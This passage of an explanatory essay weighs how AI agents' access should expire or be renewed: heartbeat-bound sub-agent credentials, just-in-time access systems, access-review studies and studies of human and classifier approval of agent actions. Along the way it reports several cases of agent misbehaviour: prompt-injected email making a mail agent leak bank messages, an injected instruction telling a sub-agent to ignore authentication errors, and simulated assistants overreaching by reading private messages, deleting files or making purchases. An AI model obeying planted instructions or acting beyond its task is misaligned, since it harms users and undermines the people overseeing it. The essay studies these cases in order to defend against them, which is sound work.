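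Attestation at renewal can stop an intruder who replaces the mail agent's software or tries to use the agent's identity from another machine. It does not stop the email with hidden instructions, because that email changes nothing the helper inspects.

### Heartbeats from a parent agent

Some AI agents start other agents and give them part of their work. Deochake describes a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software. When the assistant begins to produce patches with security flaws, the operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents hold tokens that last an hour and keep changing the software until those tokens expire.

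His remedy, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials (HBHC), makes a sub-agent's credential useless unless its parent keeps sending signs of life.

1. The parent derives a key for the sub-agent and issues it a credential tied to the parent's own heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, in the recommended setting, the parent signs a short message containing the number of the current ten-second period, and sends it to its sub-agents. This is the heartbeat.
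3. When a sub-agent calls a service, the service sends it a random challenge. The sub-agent signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is recent. It checks the parent's signature against a stored copy of the parent's public key, confirms that the credential belongs to that parent, and checks the sub-agent's signature.

The service does this without contacting anyone else, so the method works even when the network to the issuer is down. The operator can stop every sub-agent by stopping the parent, without having to send the sub-agents a message or rely on their cooperation.

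Deochake compares this with the leases of Gray and Cheriton, which a busy holder can keep forever. An HBHC credential expires when the holder's parent stops, even if the holder is still busy.

He proves an upper limit on how long a sub-agent can go on after its parent stops:

W<sub>z</sub> ≤ W<sub>max</sub> + Δh + ε

W<sub>z</sub> is the time the sub-agent has left. W<sub>max</sub> is the age of the oldest heartbeat a service will accept, 30 seconds by default. Δh is the ten seconds between heartbeats. It is included because services count age in whole periods and may accept a heartbeat for up to one period longer. ε is the difference between the parent's clock and the service's. W<sub>z</sub> is at most 40 seconds if the clocks agree and 41 if they differ by one second.

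| Test | Limit | Longest measured |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat every second | 5 s | 4.68 s |
| Heartbeat every 2 seconds | 8 s | 7.8 s |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 s | 39.2 s |
| Three levels of agents, the lowest level | 8 s | 8.16 s |
| Four levels, 49 agents | 20 s | 16.0 s |

The three-level test ran 0.16 seconds over the limit, and Deochake counts it as passed. A delay in the test's own timing might account for such a small difference, but he does not explain it.

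He also ran sub-agents on a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and killed their parent. With one-hour OAuth tokens, five sub-agents made another 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds he measured. At that rate they would have made about 14,000 by the time the tokens expired. With HBHC they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards. In another test, an injected instruction told a sub-agent to ignore authentication errors and continue. When the only defence was a filter on the model's behaviour, the sub-agent made 20 calls after revocation. With HBHC it still attempted ten calls, and the service denied them all. GPT-4o-mini is far from the strongest model, but that matters little here because the denial comes from a signature check that doesn't involve the model.

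Deochake's headline figure of a 90-fold improvement compares 40 seconds with a one-hour token. The improvement is about 22-fold against the mail agent's 15-minute token and 7.5-fold against a five-minute certificate. He tested the protocol on one workstation, partly with simulated networks, and leaves large installations across several regions to future work.

The method can also stop agents that should keep running. If heartbeats fail to arrive for 40 seconds, every sub-agent freezes. In a simulation that lost one heartbeat in ten, services wrongly denied 0.15% of attempts. A company can reduce these errors by adding a second delivery route or by accepting older heartbeats, though the latter lets an agent run longer after the company tries to stop it. A service whose clock was 30 seconds slow gave sub-agents 70 seconds instead of 40. A thief who extracts the parent's heartbeat key can keep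 the sub-agents running. Deochake would keep that key in secure hardware, and if it leaks anyway, the company has to send a revocation over the network.

He suggests giving the underlying OAuth token a long life, such as 24 hours, because access now depends on the heartbeat. Microsoft did nearly the same with its 28-hour tokens. However, Microsoft's token keeps working if an event is lost, whereas the 24-hour token becomes useless if heartbeats are lost.

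### What a check can miss

A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. In Deochake's design, the parent sends it from a loop that would keep running even while the parent wrote bad patches. He states explicitly that HBHC does not detect misbehaviour. Something else has to notice it, and then the operator has to stop the parent, so the total exposure is the time to notice plus the 40 seconds. The hidden bank messages went on for three weeks, and a heartbeat would shorten that exposure by less than 15 minutes.

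If the company set up a supervising program to send the mail agent its heartbeats and then forgot about both, the supervisor's timer would keep the agent's access active for years. Park and Sandhu's obligation to keep an advertisement open has the same weakness, since a script can hold the window open with nobody watching.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting what agents are doing, separates what an agent reports about itself from what others can establish. A server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a message from it. "Unreachable" and "stalled" are the two states that an agent must not report about itself, because a failed agent cannot be relied on to announce its failure. The specification does not cover credentials, but similar reasoning applies to them, because even a machine that works perfectly cannot be relied on to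 report that nobody needs it any more.

Some work may also continue after a credential ends. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, accept heartbeats and usage control as effective where every use passes the check. But if an agent has put a message in another provider's queue, a remote worker can still carry out the queued operation after the controller has cancelled the task, revoked the token and seen the process exit. In their tests, such late operations got through when the system only cancelled the task or only retired its authority at the source, and were rejected when it also placed a barrier at the point where the operation takes effect. Similarly, if the mail agent had set up a forwarding rule on an attacker's instructions, the mail service could go on forwarding messages after refusing the agent's next token.

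The check also depends on who supplies its evidence. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider an agent whose changes need approval from several certifiers. If the agent controls all of them, requiring several adds no protection, so the system must check who controls each one. A renewal check that accepts the mail agent's own report of its health has a simpler version of the same problem, because the agent supplies the evidence for its own renewal.

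Defenders of machine checks can concede most of this. Deochake presents HBHC as working alongside monitoring, human review and filters, which detect problems. Once they detect one, a fast stop that doesn't need the agent's cooperation is worth having, and the injection test is good evidence for it. The 40 seconds matter much more for 50 sub-agents changing live software than for an agent sorting mail.

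They can also give the check better signals by using company records that people already update for reasons unrelated to the agent. When the office manager leaves, for example, somebody closes her account. A renewal that depends on her account, or on her still holding the post that runs the mailbox, then fails automatically. Selling a domain stops a certificate from renewing in much the same way. In these cases automatic renewal recovers part of what expiry was meant to do.

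The end of the mail project in March is harder for a machine to detect, because it may not change any of these records. The company could keep a register of projects and refuse renewal to any agent whose project is closed, but somebody would have to close the entry. If entries instead expired unless a manager confirmed them, all of the agent's 15-minute checks would depend on the manager's last answer.

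## The view that access should be granted per task and never renewed

An automatic check at renewal won't detect that a project has ended if nobody has recorded that it has. People who favour access per task would leave the agent with nothing to renew. It would request access for each task, receive only what the task needed, and lose that access when the task ended. If the mail agent had no work after March, it would have no access after March.

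Engineers call this just-in-time access. Its goal is zero standing privilege, meaning no person or program keeps powerful access between tasks. Standing access stays available even when no one is using it.

Just-in-time access expires unless someone requests it again, and people seldom request access they don't need. It also limits accidents. *Just-in-Time Cloud Access* (ramimac.me, 2023) quotes Google's engineers as saying that someone who accidentally types a command to delete all the data is better off with fewer permissions at that moment.

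Tenable, which sells security software, claims that just-in-time access cuts identity risk by 75% or more, but the figure is weak. Its example is a user who has access for a 40-hour working week and lacks it for the other 128 hours, or 76% of the week. This calculation measures the reduction in hours of access rather than in break-ins, and it would show no benefit for an agent that works around the clock.

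### From eligibility to a credential

AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* describes a process in which a user requests access for a set period, the request is checked for a legitimate need, and access ends when the period does. Most systems follow the same steps.

1. An administrator makes a person or program eligible for certain rights. Eligibility allows the holder to ask for a right but not yet to use it.
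2. When a task comes up, the holder requests a named right for a stated time, usually with a reason.
3. A person or a rule approves or refuses the request.
4. The system gives the holder the right, or a credential that carries it.
5. When the time is up, the system takes the right away. For the next task, the holder starts again at step 2.

In step 5, access ends at a set time because the system usually can't tell whether the task is finished. Someone who asks for eight hours to do a ten-minute job keeps access for all eight hours unless she gives it up early.

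### Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management

Privileged Identity Management is the part of Entra that handles administrators' roles. Suppose a technician at the company occasionally changes mailbox settings, which requires the Exchange administrator role. An administrator makes her eligible for it. When she needs it, she picks the role from a list, verifies her identity, and enters a duration and a reason. If the role requires approval, the approvers get an email. Otherwise, she has the role within seconds.

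Microsoft removes the role just as fast when it expires, but warns that an application with a stored record of her role may keep letting her in. She can also give up the role early, though not in the first five minutes.

The company decides how much each step demands. Microsoft's settings allow a wide range.

| Setting | Strict choice | Loose choice |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one activation | 1 hour | 24 hours |
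| Approval | A named approver must agree | None |
| Reason | Required | Not required |
| Support ticket number | Required, but nothing checks it | Not required |
| Eligibility | Has a start and end date | Permanent |

Even the strict settings leave gaps. The technician may not have to verify her identity again if she did so earlier in the session. Once the role is active, she can use it from a different device than the one she activated it on, unless the company adds a separate policy. Microsoft's *Assign eligibility for a group in Privileged Identity Management* recommends requiring approval where membership of a group leads to an Entra role.

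A program can make the request too. Microsoft's sample call requests a role for five hours and gives a one-sentence justification. The reply has the status "Granted" and lists no approval.

### Google Cloud's version

Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a similar system, in which an entitlement sets who may request access, which roles they may receive, for how long at most, and whether anyone must approve. A requester can ask for fewer roles or resources than the entitlement allows. The system then adds the roles to the project's access policy with a time condition and removes them when the time is up.

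For sensitive roles, the company can require two levels of approval in sequence, with up to five approvals at each level. If nobody answers within 24 hours, the request expires, so an approver who ignores it blocks access. But an entitlement can also be set up without approval, in which case Google Cloud grants requests immediately.

The requester can end a grant when the work is done, which brings the length of access closer to that of the task. Google Cloud recommends this as good practice, but it depends on the requester remembering to do it.

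Google Cloud also extends the system to AI agents. An agent can have a lasting identity with no powerful roles attached, and raise its own access when an automated task needs it. Agents can also approve requests, for example by checking them against the company's ticketing system.

### Versions proposed for AI agents

Writers on AI agents want each agent to have a stable identity and narrow authority for each task. A service uses the identity to recognize which agent is calling and whom it works for. The identity alone should not let the agent do much.

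*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes basing the terms of an agent's access on what is at stake. Agents could hold standing permission for routine tasks that do little harm and are easy to undo if they belong to the organisation, have a current safety certificate, or have a good enough reputation score. In fields such as healthcare, an agent would get access only for the length of the task, and a person or outside party would approve it where appropriate.

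The paper classes drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible, so the mail agent would have standing permission to draft but need approval to send. Reading is harder to classify because a reader can't unlearn a secret. The paper also treats tasks with a lot of sensitive context as higher risk, so working in a mailbox full of contracts might not count as routine.

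Tomašev and colleagues add a rule that an agent handing work to another agent may pass on only the part of its authority that the smaller task needs, so that a compromised helper can't reach everything. If an agent can't judge whether another is trustworthy, it would ask an outside verifier before passing on anything.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to individual actions rather than whole tasks. Drawing on a review of 89 sources, they argue that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call an agent makes, such as a database query or a command to send a message, and not rely on a broad credential issued at the start. The decision would depend on who asked for the work, what that person delegated, which tool the agent is calling, and with what input, so a valid credential alone would not be enough.

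They also want a person to be able to trace each action to whoever authorised it and to contest it afterwards. They found that few documented deployments reliably make this possible while also keeping actions within what the person delegated.

Existing systems rarely limit the combined effect of many permitted actions, a gap that matters especially for narrow grants. An agent that gets separate permission to read each of 5,000 messages can still read all of them, even if every request was reasonable.

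### What deployments report

Companies have run such systems for human users for about a decade. ramimac.me lists 23 published accounts from 2015 to 2025, including ones from Netflix, Airbnb, Discord and OpenAI. In 11 of them the company built its own tool, in eight it used open-source software, and in four it bought a product. The figures below come from the few accounts that give any.

The most useful evidence comes from Segment, a customer-data company that built its own access system. Li reports in *Access Service* that the company first compared the powerful roles its staff held with those they had used in the past 30 days, and found that 60% of the access was unused. Under the new system, an engineer requests one role for a period of one day to four weeks, and a colleague who knows that role must approve the request. Approvers can refuse if the period is too long. The number of people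 with privileged access fell by 90%.

The 90% figure was measured at one moment. By the end of a 30-day window, fewer people held the roles than had used them during it, because some access had already expired. Li doesn't say how many people could get a role by requesting it. Segment also removes expired access only once a day, so a one-day grant could last nearly two days.

Instacart, the grocery company, put an expiry date on every permission its staff had in Amazon's cloud and let them renew through a chat message. According to ConductorOne, whose software it used, engineers who didn't need the access didn't renew it. "Access was cut in half," said Spencer Sheehan, an Instacart engineer, who added that people had previously approved this access every quarter.

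This is good evidence that asking the holder to act removes more access than asking a reviewer to confirm. But it supports expiry with renewal by a person, rather than access that is never renewed, because Instacart's staff were renewing their rights. The effect also depends on the small effort of sending a message, which software doesn't have to make. An agent will keep requesting a right it doesn't need if its instructions tell it to.

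Approval can also be fast. Ramp, a corporate-card company that uses the same vendor, describes an engineer who asks for access to live systems. She chooses one hour, 12 hours or a day, types "Working on ticket INFRA-2441", and gets the role in less than ten seconds.

| Published by | Access removed | Approved by rule | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, on Segment's own system | 90% fewer people with privileged access | Not given; normally a second person approves | Not given |
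| ConductorOne, on Instacart | All standing access to Amazon's cloud; access "cut in half" | 95%, from a press release | Often instant |
| Ramp, on its own use of ConductorOne | Live-system access removed from default roles; no figure | Not given | Under 10 seconds |
| Indent, on its customers | 98% less privileged network access | Not given | 5 minutes or less |

Of the four sources, only Segment was neither selling an access product nor appearing as a vendor's customer. Indent doesn't explain how it got its figures, and none of the four reports the number of requests per week. ConductorOne reports nearly 70,000 automated tasks at Instacart, but that total includes granting, renewing and removing access, and ConductorOne doesn't say what period it covers.

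The 95% figure is also ambiguous. C1 (2025), formerly ConductorOne, announced in the same release both that Instacart had automated 95% of its requests and that Instacart had moved 95% of its privileged permissions to automated access. These are different quantities, since staff may request some permissions hundreds of times and others never.

For the remaining sensitive requests, Instacart built Gadjit, a tool that uses a language model to score the risk of each one. Its engineers describe the score as a recommendation, but for low-risk roles the company uses it to approve requests automatically, and people review the records once a year.

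### Eligibility as a hidden standing grant

Critics of the view point to step 1, where somebody decided that the technician may have the Exchange role whenever she asks. That decision is itself a grant, and it lasts until somebody changes it, which can be years. Microsoft states that there is "no difference in the access given" to someone with an eligible role and someone with a permanent one, except that some people don't need it all the time.

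A company can set an end date for eligibility, but this reintroduces renewal, because the technician can request an extension as the date approaches or a renewal after it passes. Microsoft tells administrators that they need not manage these dates and can wait for the requests to arrive "for simple approval or denial". If they approve by habit, the end date adds a step but leaves the access as permanent as before.

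In *How are you handling entitlement discovery in Google Cloud PAM at scale?*, a discussion thread among Google Cloud users, Sztankowski says his company, which serves many customers, built a separate workflow in Okta to manage who is eligible to request access. The workflow limits how long eligibility lasts, but somebody must then decide who can use the workflow.

If the company requires no approval, a thief who takes over the technician's signed-in session can activate the role himself and type any reason he likes. Activation leaves a record and may send an administrator an email, so this is safer than leaving the role already active, but it doesn't stop him from getting the role.

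### When a rule approves every request

The objection is stronger when no person approves anything. Teleport's *Configure Automatic Reviews*, a guide from another access vendor, explains how to enforce "a zero standing privilege policy" while giving users access without manual approval. In its example, the software approves any request for a role named `access` from a user whose team is `demo`. An administrator can restrict the rule to certain days and hours, and denial rules override approval rules. The guide also explains how to set up AI agents as requesters.

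Teleport doesn't let users approve their own requests, but an automatic rule can approve them without anyone else's review. Similarly, Sourcegraph's *Cloud Access Control Policy* sets a goal of giving no employee access to customers' systems by default, but certain teams can get it through automatic approval.

If the mail agent worked under a rule like Teleport's and asked for 15 minutes of access at a time, the rule would approve all 35,040 requests a year, because the agent's team would never change.

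| | Refresh token | Request approved by rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sends | The token, and proof of its identity | Proof of its identity, the role it wants, and perhaps a reason |
| What the system checks | That the token is valid and belongs to this agent | That this agent's team may have this role now |
| Last decision by a person | The office manager's consent | The writing of the rule, or the last change to the agent's team |
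| If everybody forgets the agent | Access continues | Access continues |

Automatic approval rules tend to cover the most frequent requests first. In its account of Instacart, ConductorOne advises companies to move a team that always requests the same role to automatic approval. This saves approvers pointless work, and people probably need a role they request constantly. But an agent on a timer also keeps requesting the same role, whether or not anybody still wants its work.

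### Scope, purpose and records

Defenders answer that a request, unlike a refresh, names a particular right, so a company can approve a request to read one folder and refuse one to delete it. An OAuth program may ask for less access at each refresh, but it has little reason to. A just-in-time system can make narrow requests the only way to get access. This limits the damage from the email with hidden instructions, because the agent can misuse only the access it has for the current task.

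The stated purpose is less useful if nobody checks it. Microsoft's system accepts any ticket number, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for any request. A purpose becomes useful when the system compares it with a record that the requester can't alter. Google Cloud suggests an approver that looks up the ticket, which would do this. Once the support team closed ticket INFRA-2441, the next request that cited it would fail. Staff close tickets as part of their ordinary work, so access would end without a separate decision to end it.

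Records of each request are useful afterwards. Ramp can connect every visit to its live systems with a customer's problem or another stated reason. Instacart's engineers argue that each request acts as a small access review and that this is more secure than a quarterly one. Sheehan, a former auditor, said he would trust it more. His point is persuasive for requests that a person considered, but when a rule approved the request, the record shows only that the rule worked as written. Somebody has to read the records to find out whether the rule was right, and a year of the mail agent's requests would produce 35,040 nearly identical lines.

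Administrators can still use the record to find and remove eligibility that nobody uses, such as the Exchange role if the technician hasn't activated it for six months. This would have caught much of the unused access that Segment found, but not a forgotten agent that keeps requesting access.

### Work without an end

The view works best for tasks with a recognisable end, such as a database repair or a customer refund. It fits less well with sorting mail, which has no end because new messages keep arriving.

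The company could treat each message as a task. Suppose 200 messages arrive each day and the agent spends 30 seconds on each. It would then hold access for 100 minutes a day, or about 7% of the time, and a thief who broke in at a random moment would usually find no active access to steal. But the agent would make 73,000 requests a year, about twice as many as the agent that refreshes every 15 minutes. A person reviewing each request for half a minute would need 608 hours a year, so the company would have to approve them automatically, by rule.

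The hidden instructions would still reach the agent, because the attacker's own message starts the task. If the agent had access only to that message, it couldn't access the bank's mail during that task. But if it remembered the instructions, it could follow them when the bank's next message arrived, because it would be granted access to that message. The company would also have to restrict which folders the agent could use.

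Granting access per message wouldn't end it in March either, because mail keeps arriving after everybody has lost interest in the project, and each message gives the agent a new task. Access would lapse only if a person had to start each task.

Alternatively, the company could treat a fixed period as a task and grant access for that long. With Privileged Identity Management's maximum of 24 hours, somebody would have to activate the agent's role 365 times a year. With Segment's maximum of four weeks, it would be 13 times. This is the same as setting a fixed end date and requiring new consent each time, and it has the same drawbacks.

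Segment has a third option, "activity-based access", for rights that people need every day. Each use postpones the expiry, so the mail agent's access would never expire. Li explains that nobody wants to make several new requests a month. Segment doesn't offer this option for its more sensitive roles, whose holders must periodically get approval again.

Splitting the work, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, suits the mail agent better. It would sort and draft under a standing permission but ask a person before sending anything. If everybody forgot about it in March, it would keep reading the mail. But each time it tried to send a reply, somebody at the company would get a request and have a chance to ask why the agent was still running.

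## Do human approvers refuse renewals?

The best argument for having a person approve renewals is that only a person can act on information that was never recorded, such as the fact that the mail project has ended or a suspicion that the agent's drafts annoy customers.

The law often requires human review as well. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) names four sets of rules that make organisations check periodically who has access to what: SOX (a US law on company accounts), Basel III (international banking standards), MaRisk (the German regulator's risk rules for banks) and HIPAA (a US law on health records). A bank that wanted to leave all its renewals to software would also have to persuade its regulator.

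Both reasons assume that the person sometimes says no. Researchers have measured how often people refuse in access reviews and when an AI agent asks permission to act. Neither situation is quite like the office manager's monthly request, but together they show what makes people refuse.

### What access reviews remove

In an access review, a department head or system owner decides whether to keep or remove each existing right, and keeping a right amounts to renewing it. According to Baumer and colleagues, a large organisation may ask hundreds of reviewers to judge more than 100,000 rights between them, and one review may still be running when the next begins. The rules usually call for a review once a year. Some companies hold one every quarter because they fear low participation and a failed audit, so reviewers who are already too busy to answer get four times as many requests.

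Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021) studied access reviews in practice in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*. According to Baumer and colleagues, the reviewers revoked 1.2% of the rights they looked at. Baumer and colleagues also asked ten specialists, each with at least five years' experience managing access, what share of rights in medium-sized and large organisations the holders do not actually need. Their average answer was 22.8%.

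If both figures described the same organisation, 228 of every 1,000 rights would be bad and reviewers would remove 12. Even if all 12 were bad, the review would catch only about 5% of the bad rights.

The figures may not be comparable. The 22.8% is an average of ten specialists' opinions about organisations in general, not a count. The specialists were all in Germany, and the researchers knew them personally or professionally. The organisation in the case study may have had fewer bad rights than most. Its reviewers may also have removed some rights that people needed, in which case they caught less than 5%. The table shows how much depends on the true share of bad rights.

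| If this share of the reviewed rights was bad | Reviewers caught at most |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | All of them |
| 2.4% | 50% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 22.8% (the specialists' average) | 5% |

The reviewers caught at least half of the bad rights only if no more than one right in 40 was bad, which would be unusually few. Segment found that its staff had not used 60% of their powerful roles for 30 days, although people may still need a right that they have not used for a month.

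Schira (2018), who works on security compliance at Domino's Pizza, explains in *Rethinking User Access Certifications* that a low removal rate could mean either very good controls or tired reviewers. Where the access system receives a record of every departure and transfer from the personnel system, software has already removed most of the bad rights before a reviewer sees the list. Schira therefore advises companies to hold reviews less often when they remove little. That is sensible for a company with good controls, but a company whose reviewers approve everything without reading would see the same low rate and, on the same advice, would also hold reviews less often.

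### Reviewers who could look up the answer

Baumer and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by running an experiment in which they knew which rights were excessive. The 102 participants were mostly students of business informatics and IT security in Germany. Each played the manager of an invented marketing department with three teams, for graphic design, social media and events. A one-page description of each team's work gave enough information to judge every right correctly, with some thought. All participants judged the same 160 rights, 80 legitimate and 80 excessive.

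The software divided the participants into three groups of 34. One group saw a list of rights with nothing marked, another saw every right already marked "keep", and the third saw every right already marked "remove". Everyone could change any mark. The numbers of bad and good rights in the table are calculated from the averages that Baumer and colleagues give for each group.

| How the list started | Rights removed, of 160 | Bad rights removed, of 80 | Good rights removed, of 80 | Average time |
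|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing marked | 67.5 | About 60 | About 8 | 26 minutes |
| All marked "keep" | 66.1 | About 59 | About 7 | 19 minutes |
| All marked "remove" | 77.2 | About 64 | About 13 | 21 minutes |

The "remove" default led people to revoke about ten more rights than those who started with nothing marked, but the holders needed about half of those extra rights. The default changed which mistakes people made without reducing the number, and all three groups gave the correct answer about 82% of the time. The groups differed significantly in how many rights they removed, but any difference in accuracy was small enough to be chance.

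That can still be worth having. Baumer and colleagues argue that it is better to remove a right wrongly than to keep one wrongly, because the holder will notice a missing right and ask for it back, while a right kept by mistake now counts as approved. The same argument supports ceilings.

The group that started with everything marked "remove" also shows how strongly people lean towards keeping access. Its members had to change the mark to keep a right, and they did so for about 16 of the 80 bad ones, even though no colleague would have complained and they had a description of each team's work in front of them. The group with nothing marked kept 57.8% of the rights, when the correct share was 50%. Baumer and colleagues suggest that this is status quo bias, a general preference for leaving things as they are, because the rights already existed and removing one felt like a change.

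Two participants answered without reading and accepted the software's marks. The six who finished in six minutes or less were clearly less accurate than the rest, but otherwise the time people took was not measurably related to how well they did.

This experiment is the most favourable evidence for human reviewers, who removed roughly three quarters of the bad rights. But the task was much easier than in practice, because half the rights were bad, the list took about 20 minutes, and no real colleague lost any rights. Two of the four researchers work for Nexis, whose review software they used, though their finding that a simple default did not improve accuracy does little to promote it.

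### A planted command

AI agents ask for approval far more often than any access review does. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a developer's computer, has a manual mode in which it asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

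Approving 97% of requests would be right if 97% of them were harmless, so Anthropic tested people with a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm. They knew they were in a coding study but not that it was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text had changed.

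The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI model that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The rest of this table is calculated from Anthropic's figures for how often the testers and the classifier disagreed.

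| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column is relevant to designs in which a person reviews commands that a machine has already approved. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them. If both had to approve every command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

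The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

Many users avoid being asked for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users replaced repeated temporary approvals with one permanent grant, presumably because the approvals had become a nuisance.

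Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which the user approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those under the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

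The study has limits. Anthropic makes the classifier, and it published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default for most individual customers and small teams. It did not list the planted commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which might have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one planted command. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and advised against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

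The study also covers single actions, not renewals. The danger was visible in the text of the command, where a patient reader or a good classifier could find it. A request to renew the mail agent's access looks as harmless in April as it did in February, even though nobody needs the agent any more. A classifier that reads only the request is no more likely to detect this than the person is, and usually less likely. The 89% therefore does not show that a machine would refuse the right renewals. The 13.6% is more worrying, because people approved requests whose danger they could have seen by reading them.

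Anthropic's earlier post reports that, in most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. One cause was that the user had approved a similar action earlier. Automated approvers, like human ones, can therefore treat an earlier approval as a reason to approve a renewal.

Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, gives some hope. Rejecting a plan may often mean asking for a change rather than stopping the work. Still, people who approve almost every command evidently do read and object when a question matters to them, comes seldom and is in words they understand. A renewal request that described what the mail agent did last month and what it would do next month would be more like a plan. Nobody appears to have tested whether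 approvers would refuse such requests more often.

### When the agent goes beyond its task

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry. Yan had no backing from an employer or institution, and publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond anything the user had asked for.

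Of these participants, 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40.3%. For another 44, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all the overreaching ones, to the user. The remaining 35 set their own rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant could always act, must ask, or must never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

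| Overreaching action | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 61% |
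| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

The phone call raises the total because most people would probably welcome it. Without it, participants whom the assistant asked about everything approved 32% of the overreaching actions. That is far better than the testers did with planted commands, but about a third of the participants still let the assistant read their private messages or bank records for a task that did not need them.

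The 35 people who wrote their own rules did worse. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of them chose it every time. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary one, yet 23 people chose "ask" and ten chose "never". When the assistant asked, the group approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them because the user approved them when asked.

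Yan concludes that "ask" only looks like a cautious middle course, because the protection depends on how the person later answers. A company makes the same choice when it caps its mail agent's permission at 30 days unless a person approves a renewal. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, although their protection differed.

The two columns are not fully comparable, because people in the rule-writing group saw a request only if their own rule was "ask". The second column therefore leaves out those who felt strongly enough to write "never" for that kind of action. Yan also recruited extra people for this group alone after the random assignment had ended, though the results were similar without them. Above all, the day was a simulation that took about 11 minutes, and no participant's own money or messages were at risk.

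### Why approvers say yes

The usual explanation is habituation, the fading of attention when the same thing happens repeatedly, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer coding agents. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. Only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and people tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys.

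The survey also suggests that renewals would get relatively little scrutiny. People said they looked harder at a request when it was unexpected (63.6%) or when it was for permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%). A renewal arrives on a schedule and gives the holder no new access, so it lacks both features. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only be fatigue.

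But habituation cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In Yan's study, people who wrote their own rules saw fewer requests than people who were asked about everything, but approved more of the bad ones. Asking less often would help, but would not by itself make people refuse.

Bad requests are also rare, so approvers learn to say yes. Suppose the company has 40 programs with a 30-day ceiling. It would get 487 renewal requests a year, and five might be for programs that nobody wants any more. A manager who approves everything without reading would be right 99% of the time. Reading each request for half a minute would take her about four hours a year, and she would feel she had achieved little. The studies partly support this explanation.

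| Study | Share of bad requests among those shown | Share of the bad ones refused |
|---|---|---|
| Baumer and colleagues, nothing marked | 50% | About 75% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | One in each session | 14% |
| Groll and colleagues, real reviews | 23%, if the specialists are right | At most 5% |

People refused a larger share of bad requests when they saw more of them, except in the real reviews. In those reviews, either the specialists overestimated the share of bad rights or something other than rarity kept the reviewers from refusing them. The studies differ in many other ways, so the table can only suggest that rarity matters.

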